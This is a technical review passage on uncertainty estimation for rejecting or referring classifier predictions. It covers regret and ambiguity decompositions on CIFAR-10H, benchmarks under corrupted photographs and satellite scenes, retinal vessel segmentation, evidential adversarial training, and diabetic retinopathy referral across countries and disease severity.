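Dividing by 2ν_r + ν_γ makes the two weights sum to 1, with λ = (ν_r + ν_γ)/(2ν_r + ν_γ). Neither ν_r nor ν_γ can be negative, so λ is between 1/2 and 1. Regret never gets the smaller weight because it counts towards both limits, while ambiguity counts towards only one.

Two photographs from the same paper show how the order can change. People split evenly between "cat" and "dog" on photograph 1, and the classifier gives each label a probability of 0.5. Under log loss, A is 0.693 nats and E is 0. Everyone labels photograph 2 "cat", but the classifier gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so A is 0 and E is 0.598 nats.

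| λ | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Withheld first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.347 | 0.299 | Photograph 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.277 | 0.359 | Photograph 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.139 | 0.478 | Photograph 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.598 | Photograph 2 |

The order changes at λ ≈ 0.54, so a modest extra weight on regret reverses the decision. At λ = 0.6, the selector withholds the classifier's correct answer for photograph 2 before its answer for photograph 1, which is no better than a coin toss. This makes sense if someone uses the probabilities themselves, since 0.55 is a poor estimate when the label is certain. If only the predicted class matters, the regret on photograph 2 is zero, and the selector withholds photograph 1 first at every λ below 1.

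The theorem assumes that ties between images are negligible. The assumption fails when the loss counts errors, because regret is zero on every image where the classifier picks the most likely class. The best selector may then have to accept a random share of the tied images.

Chow's rule withholds a prediction when its expected loss exceeds the loss assigned to withholding. If the true expected loss were known, this threshold would remain correct on any new data, unlike one chosen to meet a target for coverage or risk. In practice the threshold can still fail, because the expected loss has to be estimated and the estimate may be wrong on new images.

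### Fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H

Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen ways of estimating uncertainty, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. They trained the networks on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with one label each, then used the CIFAR-10H labels to compute the true expected loss and regret on every test photograph. They used each method's estimate of epistemic uncertainty to decide which predictions to reject. For the ensemble and dropout under log loss, this estimate is the mutual information.

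They measured how well each signal orders the photographs, using the area under the risk-coverage curve and a matching area for regret. They rescaled both areas so that 0 is the best possible order and 1 is a random one. They also measured how well the signals detect unfamiliar images. The "near" images came from CIFAR-100, and the "far" ones included handwritten digits, house numbers and textures.

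The experiment also used two other sources of repeated labels, DCIC and APPA-REAL. DCIC is a group of eight image collections on subjects such as microscopy, plankton and tree species. APPA-REAL contains face photographs, each with several people's guesses of the subject's age. The table gives the rank correlation between the methods' order on one task and their order on another. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

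| Tasks compared | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret and selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Regret and detecting near unfamiliar images | 0.18 | – | 0.64 |
| Regret and detecting far unfamiliar images | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |

Chance differences between training runs don't explain the low figures for CIFAR-10H. When the researchers retrained the models from other random starting points, the methods' ranking on regret correlated at 0.93 with their ranking in the first run. The deep ensemble ranked first of the fourteen methods at detecting CIFAR-100 images but eighth at ordering photographs by regret. On DCIC, the method that was best on average at detecting unfamiliar images ranked fourteenth of fifteen on regret.

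The low correlation has a theoretical explanation. The best signal for detecting unfamiliar images is how common an image is in the new data divided by how common it is in the old data. This ratio doesn't involve the classes or the classifier's errors.

The correlation of 0.96 between regret and selective prediction is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two tasks are nearly the same on CIFAR-10H. Regret makes up 69% of the true expected log loss on that dataset, and ranking the photographs by regret gives almost the same order as ranking them by true expected log loss, with a correlation of 0.99.

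One likely reason is that networks trained on single labels become confident even about ambiguous photographs. Suppose people split 60 to 40 between "cat" and "dog" and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99. The unavoidable loss is 0.67 nats and the regret is 1.18 nats, both high. On a clear photograph of a cat, the same prediction has an unavoidable loss of zero and a regret of 0.01 nats.

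The DCIC results fit this explanation. Many DCIC training images have several labels, so the researchers could train networks on the full distribution of labels instead of the majority label. This lowered regret's median share of the expected loss from 59% to 37%, and its correlation with the expected loss from 0.95 to 0.76. On one collection, Treeversity#6, the methods' ranking on regret then had a correlation of only 0.25 with their ranking on selective prediction. The best signal can therefore depend on how the developer labelled the training data.

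### Total uncertainty ordered even the regret better

On CIFAR-10H, the epistemic estimate did not order images by regret better than the total estimate did, although in theory it should. The table shows the rescaled areas (lower is better) for the deep ensemble and for a network with dropout before its last layer. Under log loss, the epistemic estimate is mutual information and the total estimate is predictive entropy. When the loss counts errors, the epistemic estimate is the difference between highest probabilities described above, and the total estimate is 1 minus the highest averaged probability.

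| Method and loss | Regret, epistemic signal | Regret, total signal | Risk, epistemic signal | Risk, total signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, log loss | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.495 | 0.461 |
| Deep ensemble, errors | 0.347 | 0.066 | 0.616 | 0.275 |
| Dropout, log loss | 0.540 | 0.501 | 0.573 | 0.532 |
| Dropout, errors | 0.868 | 0.100 | 0.922 | 0.336 |

Predictive entropy had a small advantage over mutual information under log loss. The gap was much larger under a loss that counts errors, where the dropout network's epistemic signal did little better than chance. Ties in the epistemic signal probably explain much of this. The signal is zero whenever all members predict the same class, which they do on most CIFAR-10 photographs, and dropout in the last layer rarely changes the predicted class. An error that all members share therefore gets the same score as a unanimous correct prediction.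 The maximum probability still varies among those photographs, so it can rank some of the shared errors as less certain than the correct predictions.

Under log loss, total uncertainty ranked predictions by regret better than epistemic uncertainty did for twelve of the fourteen methods, and equally well for the other two. Even an operator who wants to withhold only avoidable errors would have done better with total uncertainty on these photographs.

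The rescaled areas measure only how well the images are ordered, so a poor classifier can still score well. The best order by log-loss regret came from an evidential network, a single network trained to output a distribution over possible class probabilities. Before rescaling, however, its area was the worst of the fourteen, about six times the deep ensemble's, because its regret was so large to begin with. Its accuracy was 90.3%, compared with 95.9% for the ensemble.

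### Weighting the two estimates

The theorem suggests that a method that estimates A and E separately could come closer to the best selector for any pair of limits by adding them with a suitable weight. Paplhám and colleagues measured the remaining distance to the best possible combinations of coverage, risk and regret, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is a random order.

They looked in particular at two DCIC collections, Pig and Treeversity#6, where the true expected loss and the regret order the images differently and weighting could help most. Compared with each method's best single signal, the best weighted sum reduced the gap by a median of 4% on Pig and 9% on Treeversity#6. The remaining gaps were 0.40 and 0.28, respectively. The researchers chose the weights using the test images, so a deployed system that fixes its weights in advance would probably gain less.

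The theorem concerns the true A and E, and the small gains suggest that current estimates of them are too poor for the weights to matter much. The combinations here are fixed sums of a method's own two estimates, so these results don't cover combinations that learn their weights from other signals or on shifted data.

### Whether the two estimates measure different things

Two years earlier, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh had raised a more basic doubt about such estimates in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They ran nineteen methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve produce a distribution over predictions, so the entropy decomposition applies to them. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.88 or above for eleven of them. They concluded that the two estimates capture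 the same thing.

They considered the objection that ambiguity and lack of knowledge might go together. ImageNet has fewer training photographs in its ambiguous regions, so networks should know less about them. They estimated that this could account for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also showed that a low correlation was achievable, by pairing an ordinary network with a measure of how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The two signals had a correlation of only 0.15.

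Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true values of the two parts are correlated as well. On CIFAR-10H, the unavoidable log loss and the regret have a rank correlation of 0.87, so even perfect estimates of both would be highly correlated. The evidential network's two estimates have a correlation of 0.999, yet the network came closer to the best combinations of coverage, risk and regret than any other method on CIFAR-10H, with a gap of 0.06 against a median of 0.27.

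The reply shows that a high correlation doesn't prove failure, but it doesn't show that the estimates work. The correlation of 0.87 comes from CIFAR-10H, so it doesn't refute the limit of 0.45 on ImageNet. The correlation between the true parts also depends on the loss, and falls to 0.22 when the loss counts errors. On Pig, the true parts are almost unrelated even under log loss, yet weighting the two estimates gained only 4%. This test doesn't rely on correlation, and it supports the earlier conclusion that current methods don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty well.

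The choice of method mattered little for withholding predictions in the older benchmark. Mucsányi and colleagues averaged the accuracy of accepted predictions over all coverage levels on ImageNet. Every method except the one based on feature distance scored above 0.91, and only a few beat an ordinary network.

### How far fifty labels can stand in for the truth

All the regret figures treat the annotators' labels as the true class probabilities, but fifty labels give only a rough estimate. If the true split is 90 to 10, the observed share is typically off by about four percentage points. Most of the DCIC collections have fewer images than CIFAR-10H. On three of the eight, the methods' ranking by regret varied too much between training runs to use, so Paplhám and colleagues left those three out of the medians. The labels also record what people see in a photograph, and fifty people can make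 the same mistake, just as five networks can.

Regret measured this way includes every difference between a network's predictions and the annotators' labels, so an unsuitable architecture or imperfect training increases it, as does a shortage of data. When the researchers increased the training set from 2,000 to 10,000 photographs, the average regret fell from 2.19 to 0.59 nats. But they used one architecture per dataset and can't tell how much of the remaining regret more data would remove.

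The regret results also come from unshifted test photographs. The unfamiliar images were used only to test whether a signal can tell them apart from familiar ones, and no one has fifty labels per image for the degraded versions in CIFAR-10C. These results therefore don't show whether entropy would keep its advantage over mutual information under dataset shift.

Mucsányi and colleagues did degrade their test images, but with ordinary labels, so they could measure errors and not regret. On ImageNet, the AUROC for detecting errors stayed almost constant as the damage increased, even though accuracy fell below 25% at the highest level. On CIFAR-10, the same kinds of damage lowered the AUROC along with accuracy. The researchers suggest this may be because ImageNet's training photographs are much more varied.

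## Images degraded step by step: photographs in 2019, satellite scenes in 2026

Researchers can corrupt photographs one level at a time and count a classifier's errors at each level. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, which they believed was the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under dataset shift. They wanted to know whether a classifier becomes less certain as it becomes less accurate. Every rejection signal computed from the classifier's probabilities relies on this relationship.

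### The 2019 comparison

The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 80 damaged versions of each test set, covering 16 kinds of damage, such as Gaussian blur, at five levels of severity. The corruption algorithms came from Hendrycks and Dietterich. The researchers mainly compared a single ordinary network, the baseline, with Monte Carlo dropout using 128 passes per image, dropout in the last layer only, deep ensembles of ten networks, and temperature scaling.

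Temperature scaling is the standard way to correct a network's confidence after training. It divides the network's raw outputs by a constant T, which engineers fit on held-out images, before softmax turns them into probabilities. If the raw outputs for two classes differ by 4, the predicted class gets a probability of 98.2%. Setting T = 2 halves the difference and lowers the probability to 88.1%. Scaling never changes the predicted class. With two classes it also preserves the ranking of images by confidence, because T divides every difference equally, but with more classes the ranking can change.

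Ovadia and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error. They sorted the predictions into bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of images in its bin. If a network is 90% confident on average in one bin and right 70% of the time, that bin's gap is 0.20.

Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the corruption became more severe. The table gives the calibration error on the corrupted test sets.

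| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

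Temperature scaling worked well under light damage, with an error of 0.022 at the lower quartile on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.031 for the ensemble. Under heavy damage it did much worse than the ensemble, because the researchers had fitted T on clean images and the method doesn't adjust it when accuracy drops. Size alone doesn't explain the ensemble's advantage, since single networks with twice as many filters did no better under medium or heavy damage.

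A network that gave every image the same probabilities could be perfectly calibrated, but it would be useless for deciding which predictions to withhold. The Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, penalizes both poor calibration and a failure to tell easy images from hard ones. On ImageNet, dropout had less than half the single network's median calibration error, but its median Brier score was slightly worse, at 0.754 against 0.733.

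The researchers also measured accuracy among predictions above a given confidence, which is close to what an operator with a fixed threshold would see. On photographs with the third level of Gaussian blur, ensembles and dropout were more accurate at high confidence than the other methods. On handwritten digits rotated by 60 degrees, variational inference, which learns a distribution over the network's weights, made the fewest confident errors, although it was the least accurate method on upright digits. Variational inference was hard to get working on larger datasets.

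Ideally, entropy would rise as accuracy falls. Ovadia and colleagues plotted entropy mainly for inputs from outside the training classes, where it often stayed low. Most of their digit classifiers had very low entropy when shown letters. On news articles, only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy for those from unfamiliar newsgroups.

The networks used an old design, published in 2016, with 20 layers for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet, but the main results have held up. On CIFAR-10C, Rabanser and Papernot saw classifiers become confidently wrong as the corruption grew. They also found that deep ensembles, unlike temperature scaling, improve the order in which a selector accepts predictions.

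### Satellite scenes under cloud, noise and blur

Many current systems start from a large pretrained network. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. Eight were geospatial foundation models, pretrained on satellite or aerial images for reuse in many tasks. Seven were pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one was a baseline of random filters. The researchers froze each encoder and trained a single linear layer on its features for each of four collections of labelled scenes: ADVANCE, m-EuroSAT, RESISC45 and So2Sat, each with 10 to 45 classes.

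They corrupted the test scenes in three ways, again at five levels of severity. Simulated cloud and its shadow covered about 20% of the pixels at the lowest level and the whole scene at the highest. Sensor noise imitated a failing detector, and motion blur smeared the scene over 3 to 21 pixels. The table shows the error rate averaged over all encoders and datasets.

| Corruption | Clean | Level 3 | Level 5 |
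|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | 16% | 66% | 85% |
| Sensor noise | 16% | 85% | 92% |
| Motion blur | 16% | 34% | 53% |

Confidence fell much less than accuracy. Under level 3 cloud, the encoders' average calibration error was about 0.35, nearly all of it overconfidence. With accuracy at 34%, this implies average confidence of around 69%. At level 5, accuracy was 15% and average confidence was still around 65%. An operator who accepts any prediction with a stated chance of error below 20% would therefore accept many whose real chance of error is far higher.

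An encoder's results on clean scenes were a poor guide to its results under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders by calibration error on clean scenes and again under level 3 cloud, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.07 (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation). The same comparison for accuracy gave 0.39. They cite two studies from the intervening years, by Minderer and colleagues and by Tao and colleagues, which found that accuracy and good calibration tend to go together mainly among the best performers, and that this relationship doesn't carry over between datasets.

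### What withholding could and could not remove

To test rejection, the researchers withheld the 10% of predictions with the lowest maximum probability. This raised accuracy on clean scenes, but the gain shrank towards zero as severity rose and turned slightly negative for a few encoders. They conclude that withholding predictions by confidence cannot catch errors made with high confidence.

Part of that decline comes from the high error rate itself, and no signal would have looked useful at the highest cloud level in this test. If 66% of the predictions are wrong, even a perfect selector that withholds a tenth of them can only raise accuracy from 34% to 37.8%. At an error rate of 85%, it can gain at most 1.7 percentage points, compared with 9.3 on clean scenes.

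Their second measure is fairer because it covers every level of coverage. It is the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, meaning the area minus what a perfect order would give. Averaged over the encoders, it rose from 0.038 on clean scenes to 0.187 under level 3 cloud and 0.201 under level 5. These figures also depend on the error rate, but that can be corrected for. If a is the accuracy, a random order has an expected excess area of −a ln a. Dividing by this puts the results on a scale from 0 for a perfect order to 1 for a random one:

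| Scenes | Accuracy | Excess area | Excess area of a random order | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.038 | 0.146 | 0.26 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 0.34 | 0.187 | 0.367 | 0.51 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 0.15 | 0.201 | 0.285 | 0.71 |
| Motion blur, level 5 | 0.47 | 0.148 | 0.355 | 0.42 |

The ratios are lower bounds, because they use the average accuracy instead of each encoder's own. They show a serious ranking failure, but under level 3 cloud the ranking may still have been much better than random. Withholding more than a tenth of the predictions could therefore have removed some of the errors. But even a perfect selector would have to withhold about 64% of the predictions at that level to bring selective risk down to 5%.

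Lehmann and colleagues tried three ways to correct the classifiers' confidence. Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, had almost no effect on calibration under level 3 cloud. For the geospatial encoders, the average calibration error went from 0.400 to 0.403. Replacing the linear layer with a Gaussian process, which gives a distribution over possible classifiers, roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean scenes, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

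The third attempt, an ensemble, lowered the calibration error under level 5 cloud by 0.182 for one encoder but raised it by 0.027 for another. Its members were five linear layers on the same frozen features, so we can infer little from this test about an ensemble of separately trained networks, which was the strongest method in 2019. The rejection test used only the maximum probability, so it doesn't show whether entropy or mutual information would have ordered the scenes better.

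### How a damaged image becomes a confident error

A linear layer gives each class a score, w_c · f + b_c, where f is the image's feature vector and w_c and b_c are learned for class c. With two classes, "forest" and "lake", the prediction depends only on the difference between their scores. If the forest score minus the lake score is g, the probability of forest is 1/(1 + e^(−g)).

Cloud changes the features from f to f + δ, which changes the gap by (w_forest − w_lake) · δ. Suppose a clean forest scene has a gap of 3:

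| Change in the gap | New gap | Prediction | Its probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Forest | 0.953 | 0.19 |
| −3 | 0 | Tie | 0.500 | 0.69 |
| −6 | −3 | Lake | 0.953 | 0.19 |

As damage increases, entropy rises and then falls back to where it started. Moderate damage moves the scene's features to the boundary between the classes, where the classifier is uncertain. Heavier damage moves them past the boundary, into a region that the classifier confidently assigns to the wrong class. The probability depends on how far the features lie from the boundary, not on whether any training image had similar features.

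Mutual information rises here only if the members place the image on different sides of the decision boundary or at different distances from it. This is less likely when the members share features than when each network was trained separately.

Lehmann and colleagues counted the test scenes whose features had moved more than the median distance and whose prediction was wrong with a confidence above 0.9. A rule that accepts predictions above 90% confidence would accept all of these errors. They made up 9.9% of scenes, averaged over 15 encoders and the three corruptions. The share was 14% for the geospatial encoders and 6% for those trained on ordinary photographs.

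The researchers also found that corruption disturbed the geospatial encoders' features less. Their similarity measure, which is 1 when corruption fully preserves the arrangement of the features, averaged about 0.82 for the geospatial encoders and 0.61 for the others. They suggest that if the features stay stable, the linear layer's input doesn't change enough to lower its confidence. However, the linear layer was fixed, so a prediction can change only if the image's features cross a boundary between classes. The similarity measure subtracts the average feature vector, so it ignores any movement that all the images share. A set of cloudy scenes could move together across a boundary and still score close to 1, which would explain how the features can look stable while the predictions change.

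No experiment has tested this explanation. Encoders with more stable features tended to show a larger rise in calibration error in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, but the correlation was statistically significant in only six. Panopticon, a geospatial encoder built to handle images from any sensor, had stable features but was the least overconfident. The two groups of encoders also differ in architecture and size. Training on ordinary photographs often includes deliberately blurred and recoloured images, which could account for part of the gap.

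### Cases where the ranking held up better

Ranking doesn't always collapse along with accuracy, as the ImageNet experiment by Mucsányi and colleagues showed.

In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) reports a similar contrast at the level of pixels. The model marks which pixels of a retinal photograph belong to blood vessels, and a selector withholds its predictions for individual pixels. Maganti added noise and blur to the photographs and, at the strong level, also cut their resolution to a quarter. The Dice score measures the overlap between the marked vessels and the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

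| Damage | Dice | AUROC of uncertainty for wrong pixels | Errors removed by withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.765 | 45.6% |
| Mild | 0.517 | 0.648 | 7.9% |
| Strong | 0.186 | 0.655 | 25.0% |

The last column shows the relative drop in the error rate among accepted pixels. This matters most to an operator, and even mild damage removed most of the benefit. Under strong damage, AUROC's margin above chance (0.5) fell from 0.265 to 0.155, a loss of 42%. Maganti instead emphasizes that AUROC itself fell by only 14% while Dice fell by about 75%. Dice also exaggerates the damage, because it gives no credit for correctly labelled background pixels. Vessels usually fill 10–15% of a retinal photograph, so a model that labelled every pixel as background would have a Dice score of 0 but still be right about at least 85% of the pixels.

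The ranking held up better when Maganti applied the model to two other retinal collections without retraining it. Dice fell from 0.791 to about 0.727 on both, while AUROC fell from 0.850 to 0.846 on one and 0.835 on the other. In this task, both errors and uncertainty cluster along vessel edges and thin vessels, in familiar and unfamiliar photographs alike. A classifier that gives one answer for the whole image can't benefit from this pattern. A selector can also rank the pixels within each photograph correctly without showing which photographs are too poor to use.

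Temperature scaling didn't help Maganti's selector. With Monte Carlo dropout, it left AUROC at 0.722, as expected with two classes, and raised the calibration error from 0.035 to 0.043.

### Training a classifier to be less sure of damaged images

In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) changed the training, whereas the repairs so far left the encoder or network unchanged. They build on adversarial training, which trains the network on images with tiny changes designed to cause errors. Their network outputs a positive number for each class, which they treat as the amount of evidence for that class. Dividing each number by the total gives the class probabilities, whose entropy is the rejection signal. Training penalizes the network when a small deliberate change to an image shifts this evidence.

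The method is mainly meant to resist deliberate attacks, but the researchers also tested the networks on CIFAR-10C, with 15 kinds of corruption. Their main measure, which Traub and colleagues recommend, is the share of all images that are accepted but misclassified, averaged over all coverage levels. The table compares the method with plain adversarial training under the basic training set-up.

| Corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs | Plain adversarial training | Evidential adversarial training |
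|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 23.9% | 20.1% |
| AUROC for detecting errors | 0.851 | 0.841 |
| Average share of accepted errors | 5.58% | 4.58% |

The new method let fewer errors through, although it was slightly worse at ranking them. The averaged measure can be split to show why. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn image is an error and is trusted more than a second randomly drawn image. With an error rate r, this gives

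r²/2 + r(1 − r)(1 − AUROC).

The first term covers pairs of errors, and the second covers pairs of an error and a correct prediction. If the evidential network had kept its own error rate but ranked as well as plain adversarial training, the result would have been about 4.4% instead of 4.58%, so the whole improvement came from making fewer errors.

The evidential network's AUROC ranking depended on how the researchers varied the training images. With AutoAugment, a learned set of image changes, it had the highest AUROC of the seven methods on corrupted photographs, at 0.834 against 0.825 for plain adversarial training. With Cutout, which hides part of each training image, it was behind again, at 0.816 against 0.838. The evidential network had the lowest average share of accepted errors in all four training set-ups.

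Plain adversarial training is another case in which the ranking declined less than accuracy. From clean to corrupted photographs, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 76.1%, while AUROC fell only from 0.868 to 0.851. The figures for corrupted photographs average over mild and severe damage, so they may hide a larger drop at the most severe levels.

All the competing methods used adversarial training, which usually lowers accuracy on clean images. The evidential network classified 88.2% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 95.9% for the ensemble of ordinary networks that Paplhám and colleagues tested. Sournac and colleagues didn't include an ordinary ensemble, so it isn't known whether one would accept fewer errors than the evidential network on corrupted photographs. They also didn't test a threshold fixed on clean photographs. Such a threshold could still accept too many errors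 on corrupted photographs, where the evidential network's error rate was about 70% higher.

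## Retinal scans: a new country and more severe disease

Researchers can control how much synthetic noise or blur damages an image, but a clinic that adopts a classifier developed elsewhere usually has both a different camera and different patients. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) tested that situation in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, using the RETINA benchmark, which they first presented in 2021. The classifiers were trained to detect diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness.

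Medical experts had graded each scan from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage). The researchers merged the grades into two classes and counted moderate disease (grade 2) or worse as diseased, because international guidelines recommend seeing an eye specialist from that grade on.

For the country shift, networks were trained on 35,126 US scans from the EyePACS collection, then tested on 42,670 other US scans and on 2,929 scans from APTOS, an Indian collection. The Indian scans came from different equipment and patients, and they were noisier, with blur and poor lighting.

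For the severity shift, the training data excluded all severe and advanced cases (grades 3 and 4). The networks were tested on 40,727 scans with at most moderate disease and on 3,524 scans with severe or advanced disease.

The benchmark compares twelve methods. Four matter most here: a single network, Monte Carlo dropout with five passes, a deep ensemble of three networks, and a dropout ensemble, which runs three dropout networks five times each.

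### Referral curves, and why the score was entropy

In the benchmark, the researchers refer the most uncertain scans to a medical expert and score the classifier on the rest. Repeating this with the referred share ranging from 0 to 100% gives a referral curve. This is a risk-coverage curve plotted against the share referred instead of the share kept, so referring 70% of the scans means 30% coverage. Random referral leaves accuracy unchanged on average, so a useful uncertainty score has to make accuracy rise as the referred share grows. The researchers set the share separately for each test set, so the curves test how well the score ranks scans within that set, not whether a threshold chosen on earlier data fits new data.

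Separate curves show accuracy and AUC. AUC here is the chance that the model gives a random diseased scan a higher disease probability than a random healthy one. It measures how well the model diagnoses disease, whereas the AUROC in earlier sections measures error detection.

Band and colleagues chose predictive entropy as the referral score because an ideal score would track the classifier's errors, whether they arise because a scan is ambiguous or because the classifier has not learned enough. Mutual information is meant to capture only the second source of error. Entropy also works for a single network, whose mutual information is always zero. However, they did not test entropy against mutual information.

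*Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* later compared entropy and mutual information on the DDR collection of retinal scans. Its classifier was a Bayesian last layer on top of a frozen, pretrained network. Across all 1,878 validation scans, the classifier missed 129 diseased cases and raised 307 false alarms. Referring the 20% of scans with the highest entropy left 72 missed cases and 194 false alarms, while referring the 20% with the highest mutual information left 83 and 223. Maximum probability gave the same result as entropy, as it always does with two classes. Entropy did better in this comparison, but only the last layer varied, which had also put mutual information at a disadvantage in the ImageNet test by Schweighofer and colleagues.

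### Indian scans: better diagnosis, worse referral

Before any referral, AUC was higher on the Indian scans than on the US scans for all twelve methods. The British National Health Service requires automated systems to reach at least 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Only the dropout methods met this standard on the US scans, but nearly every method met it on the Indian scans. From these results alone, one would conclude that the networks still worked well on scans from the new country.

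The referral curves gave a very different picture. The tables show accuracy and AUC on the scans that remained after referral.

| Accuracy | US, none referred | US, 50% | US, 70% | India, none referred | India, 50% | India, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 96.5% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| Dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 98.1% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 97.2% | 97.9% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% |
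| Dropout ensemble | 91.6% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 87.6% | 88.0% | 87.7% |

| AUC | US, none referred | US, 50% | US, 70% | India, none referred | India, 50% | India, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.874 | 0.911 | 0.949 | 0.922 | 0.801 | 0.554 |
| Dropout | 0.914 | 0.953 | 0.974 | 0.940 | 0.874 | 0.653 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.903 | 0.917 | 0.950 | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.674 |
| Dropout ensemble | 0.925 | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.941 | 0.868 | 0.623 |

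An AUC of 0.554 is close to guessing, even though these are the scans on which the single network was most certain. Sensitivity times specificity on these scans cannot exceed the AUC, because every correctly detected diseased scan has a higher disease probability than every correctly cleared healthy one. If the network cleared all of these healthy scans, it must have missed at least about 45% of the diseased ones.

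Band and colleagues conclude that for most methods the uncertainty estimates were no better than random referral. For accuracy, this fits the single network and the dropout ensemble, but it is too harsh on the deep ensemble, whose error rate fell from 12.5% to 7.6% when half the scans were referred. The ensemble's trouble was among its most certain predictions. The published accuracies imply these error rates on the Indian scans:

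| Method | Least certain 50% | Next 20% | Most certain 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 15.2% | 9.1% | 14.6% |
| Dropout | 14.5% | 12.1% | 11.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 17.4% | 4.2% | 9.9% |
| Dropout ensemble | 12.8% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

On US scans, the deep ensemble's error rate fell from 16.6% in the least certain group to 3.9% in the middle group and 2.1% in the most certain group. On Indian scans, its error rate was more than twice as high in the most certain group as in the middle group. Referring more than half of the Indian scans therefore removed good predictions and kept worse ones. The uncertainty ranking failed mainly among the most confident predictions.

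Entropy didn't flag the Indian scans as unfamiliar either. With the single network, a randomly chosen Indian scan had higher entropy than a randomly chosen US scan only 38% of the time. Entropy tended to be lower on the Indian scans for ten of the twelve methods.

The class mix had changed too, with about 41% of the Indian scans showing referable disease, compared with 19% of the US test scans. The researchers resampled the Indian scans to match the US mix of grades, but referral improved only slightly and, at high referral rates, remained much worse than on US scans. They suspect that differences in the equipment or the patients explain the remaining gap.

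Some methods did benefit from referral. Mean-field variational inference had one of the lowest accuracies on US scans, but on Indian scans, referring half the cases raised its accuracy from 84.1% to 92.1%, and referring 70% raised it to 92.7%. This fits Ovadia and colleagues' result on rotated digits, where variational inference made the fewest confident errors.

Preprocessing also mattered. The standard procedure subtracts the local average colour from each scan. When the researchers computed that average over a wider area, the deep ensemble's AUC at 70% referral rose from 0.674 to 0.822. They also chose each method's training settings using 733 labelled Indian scans, without training on them. The dropout ensemble's accuracy on the Indian test scans, averaged over all referral rates, rose from 89.0% to 91.1%, with almost no loss on US scans, but the deep ensemble's fell slightly. A clinic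 with no labelled scans of its own couldn't choose settings this way.

Entropy failed even more clearly in the RETFound study, which took a classifier trained on APTOS and tested it on DDR. Its last layer was designed to make it less certain about features far from those in training. The classifier missed 616 diseased scans, and 519 of those remained after the 20% of scans with the highest entropy went to an expert. Random referral would have left about 493. Referral by entropy did better on false alarms, which are less dangerous in screening than missed disease. It cut them from 137 to 59, so total errors fell slightly more than they would have with random referral.

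### More severe disease: referral helped most methods

Every scan in the severe test set shows disease. AUC compares diseased scans with healthy ones, so it is undefined there, and accuracy is the same as sensitivity. A classifier that called every scan diseased would score 100%, so accuracy on this set should be read alongside accuracy on the milder scans.

| Accuracy | Milder scans, none referred | Milder, 50% | Milder, 70% | Severe scans, none referred | Severe, 50% | Severe, 70% |
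|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 87.9% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 74.4% | 93.2% | 98.6% |
| Dropout | 90.5% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 86.4% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 89.3% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 74.5% | 89.8% | 97.0% |
| Dropout ensemble | 91.4% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 87.4% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

The single network missed about 900 of the 3,524 severe cases. Referring the half with the highest entropy left about 120 misses, whereas random referral would have left about 450. With dropout, referring half left about nine misses. Referral helped less with radial mean-field inference, a variational method that recognized only 52% of the severe cases. Referring 70% of them raised that to 64%.

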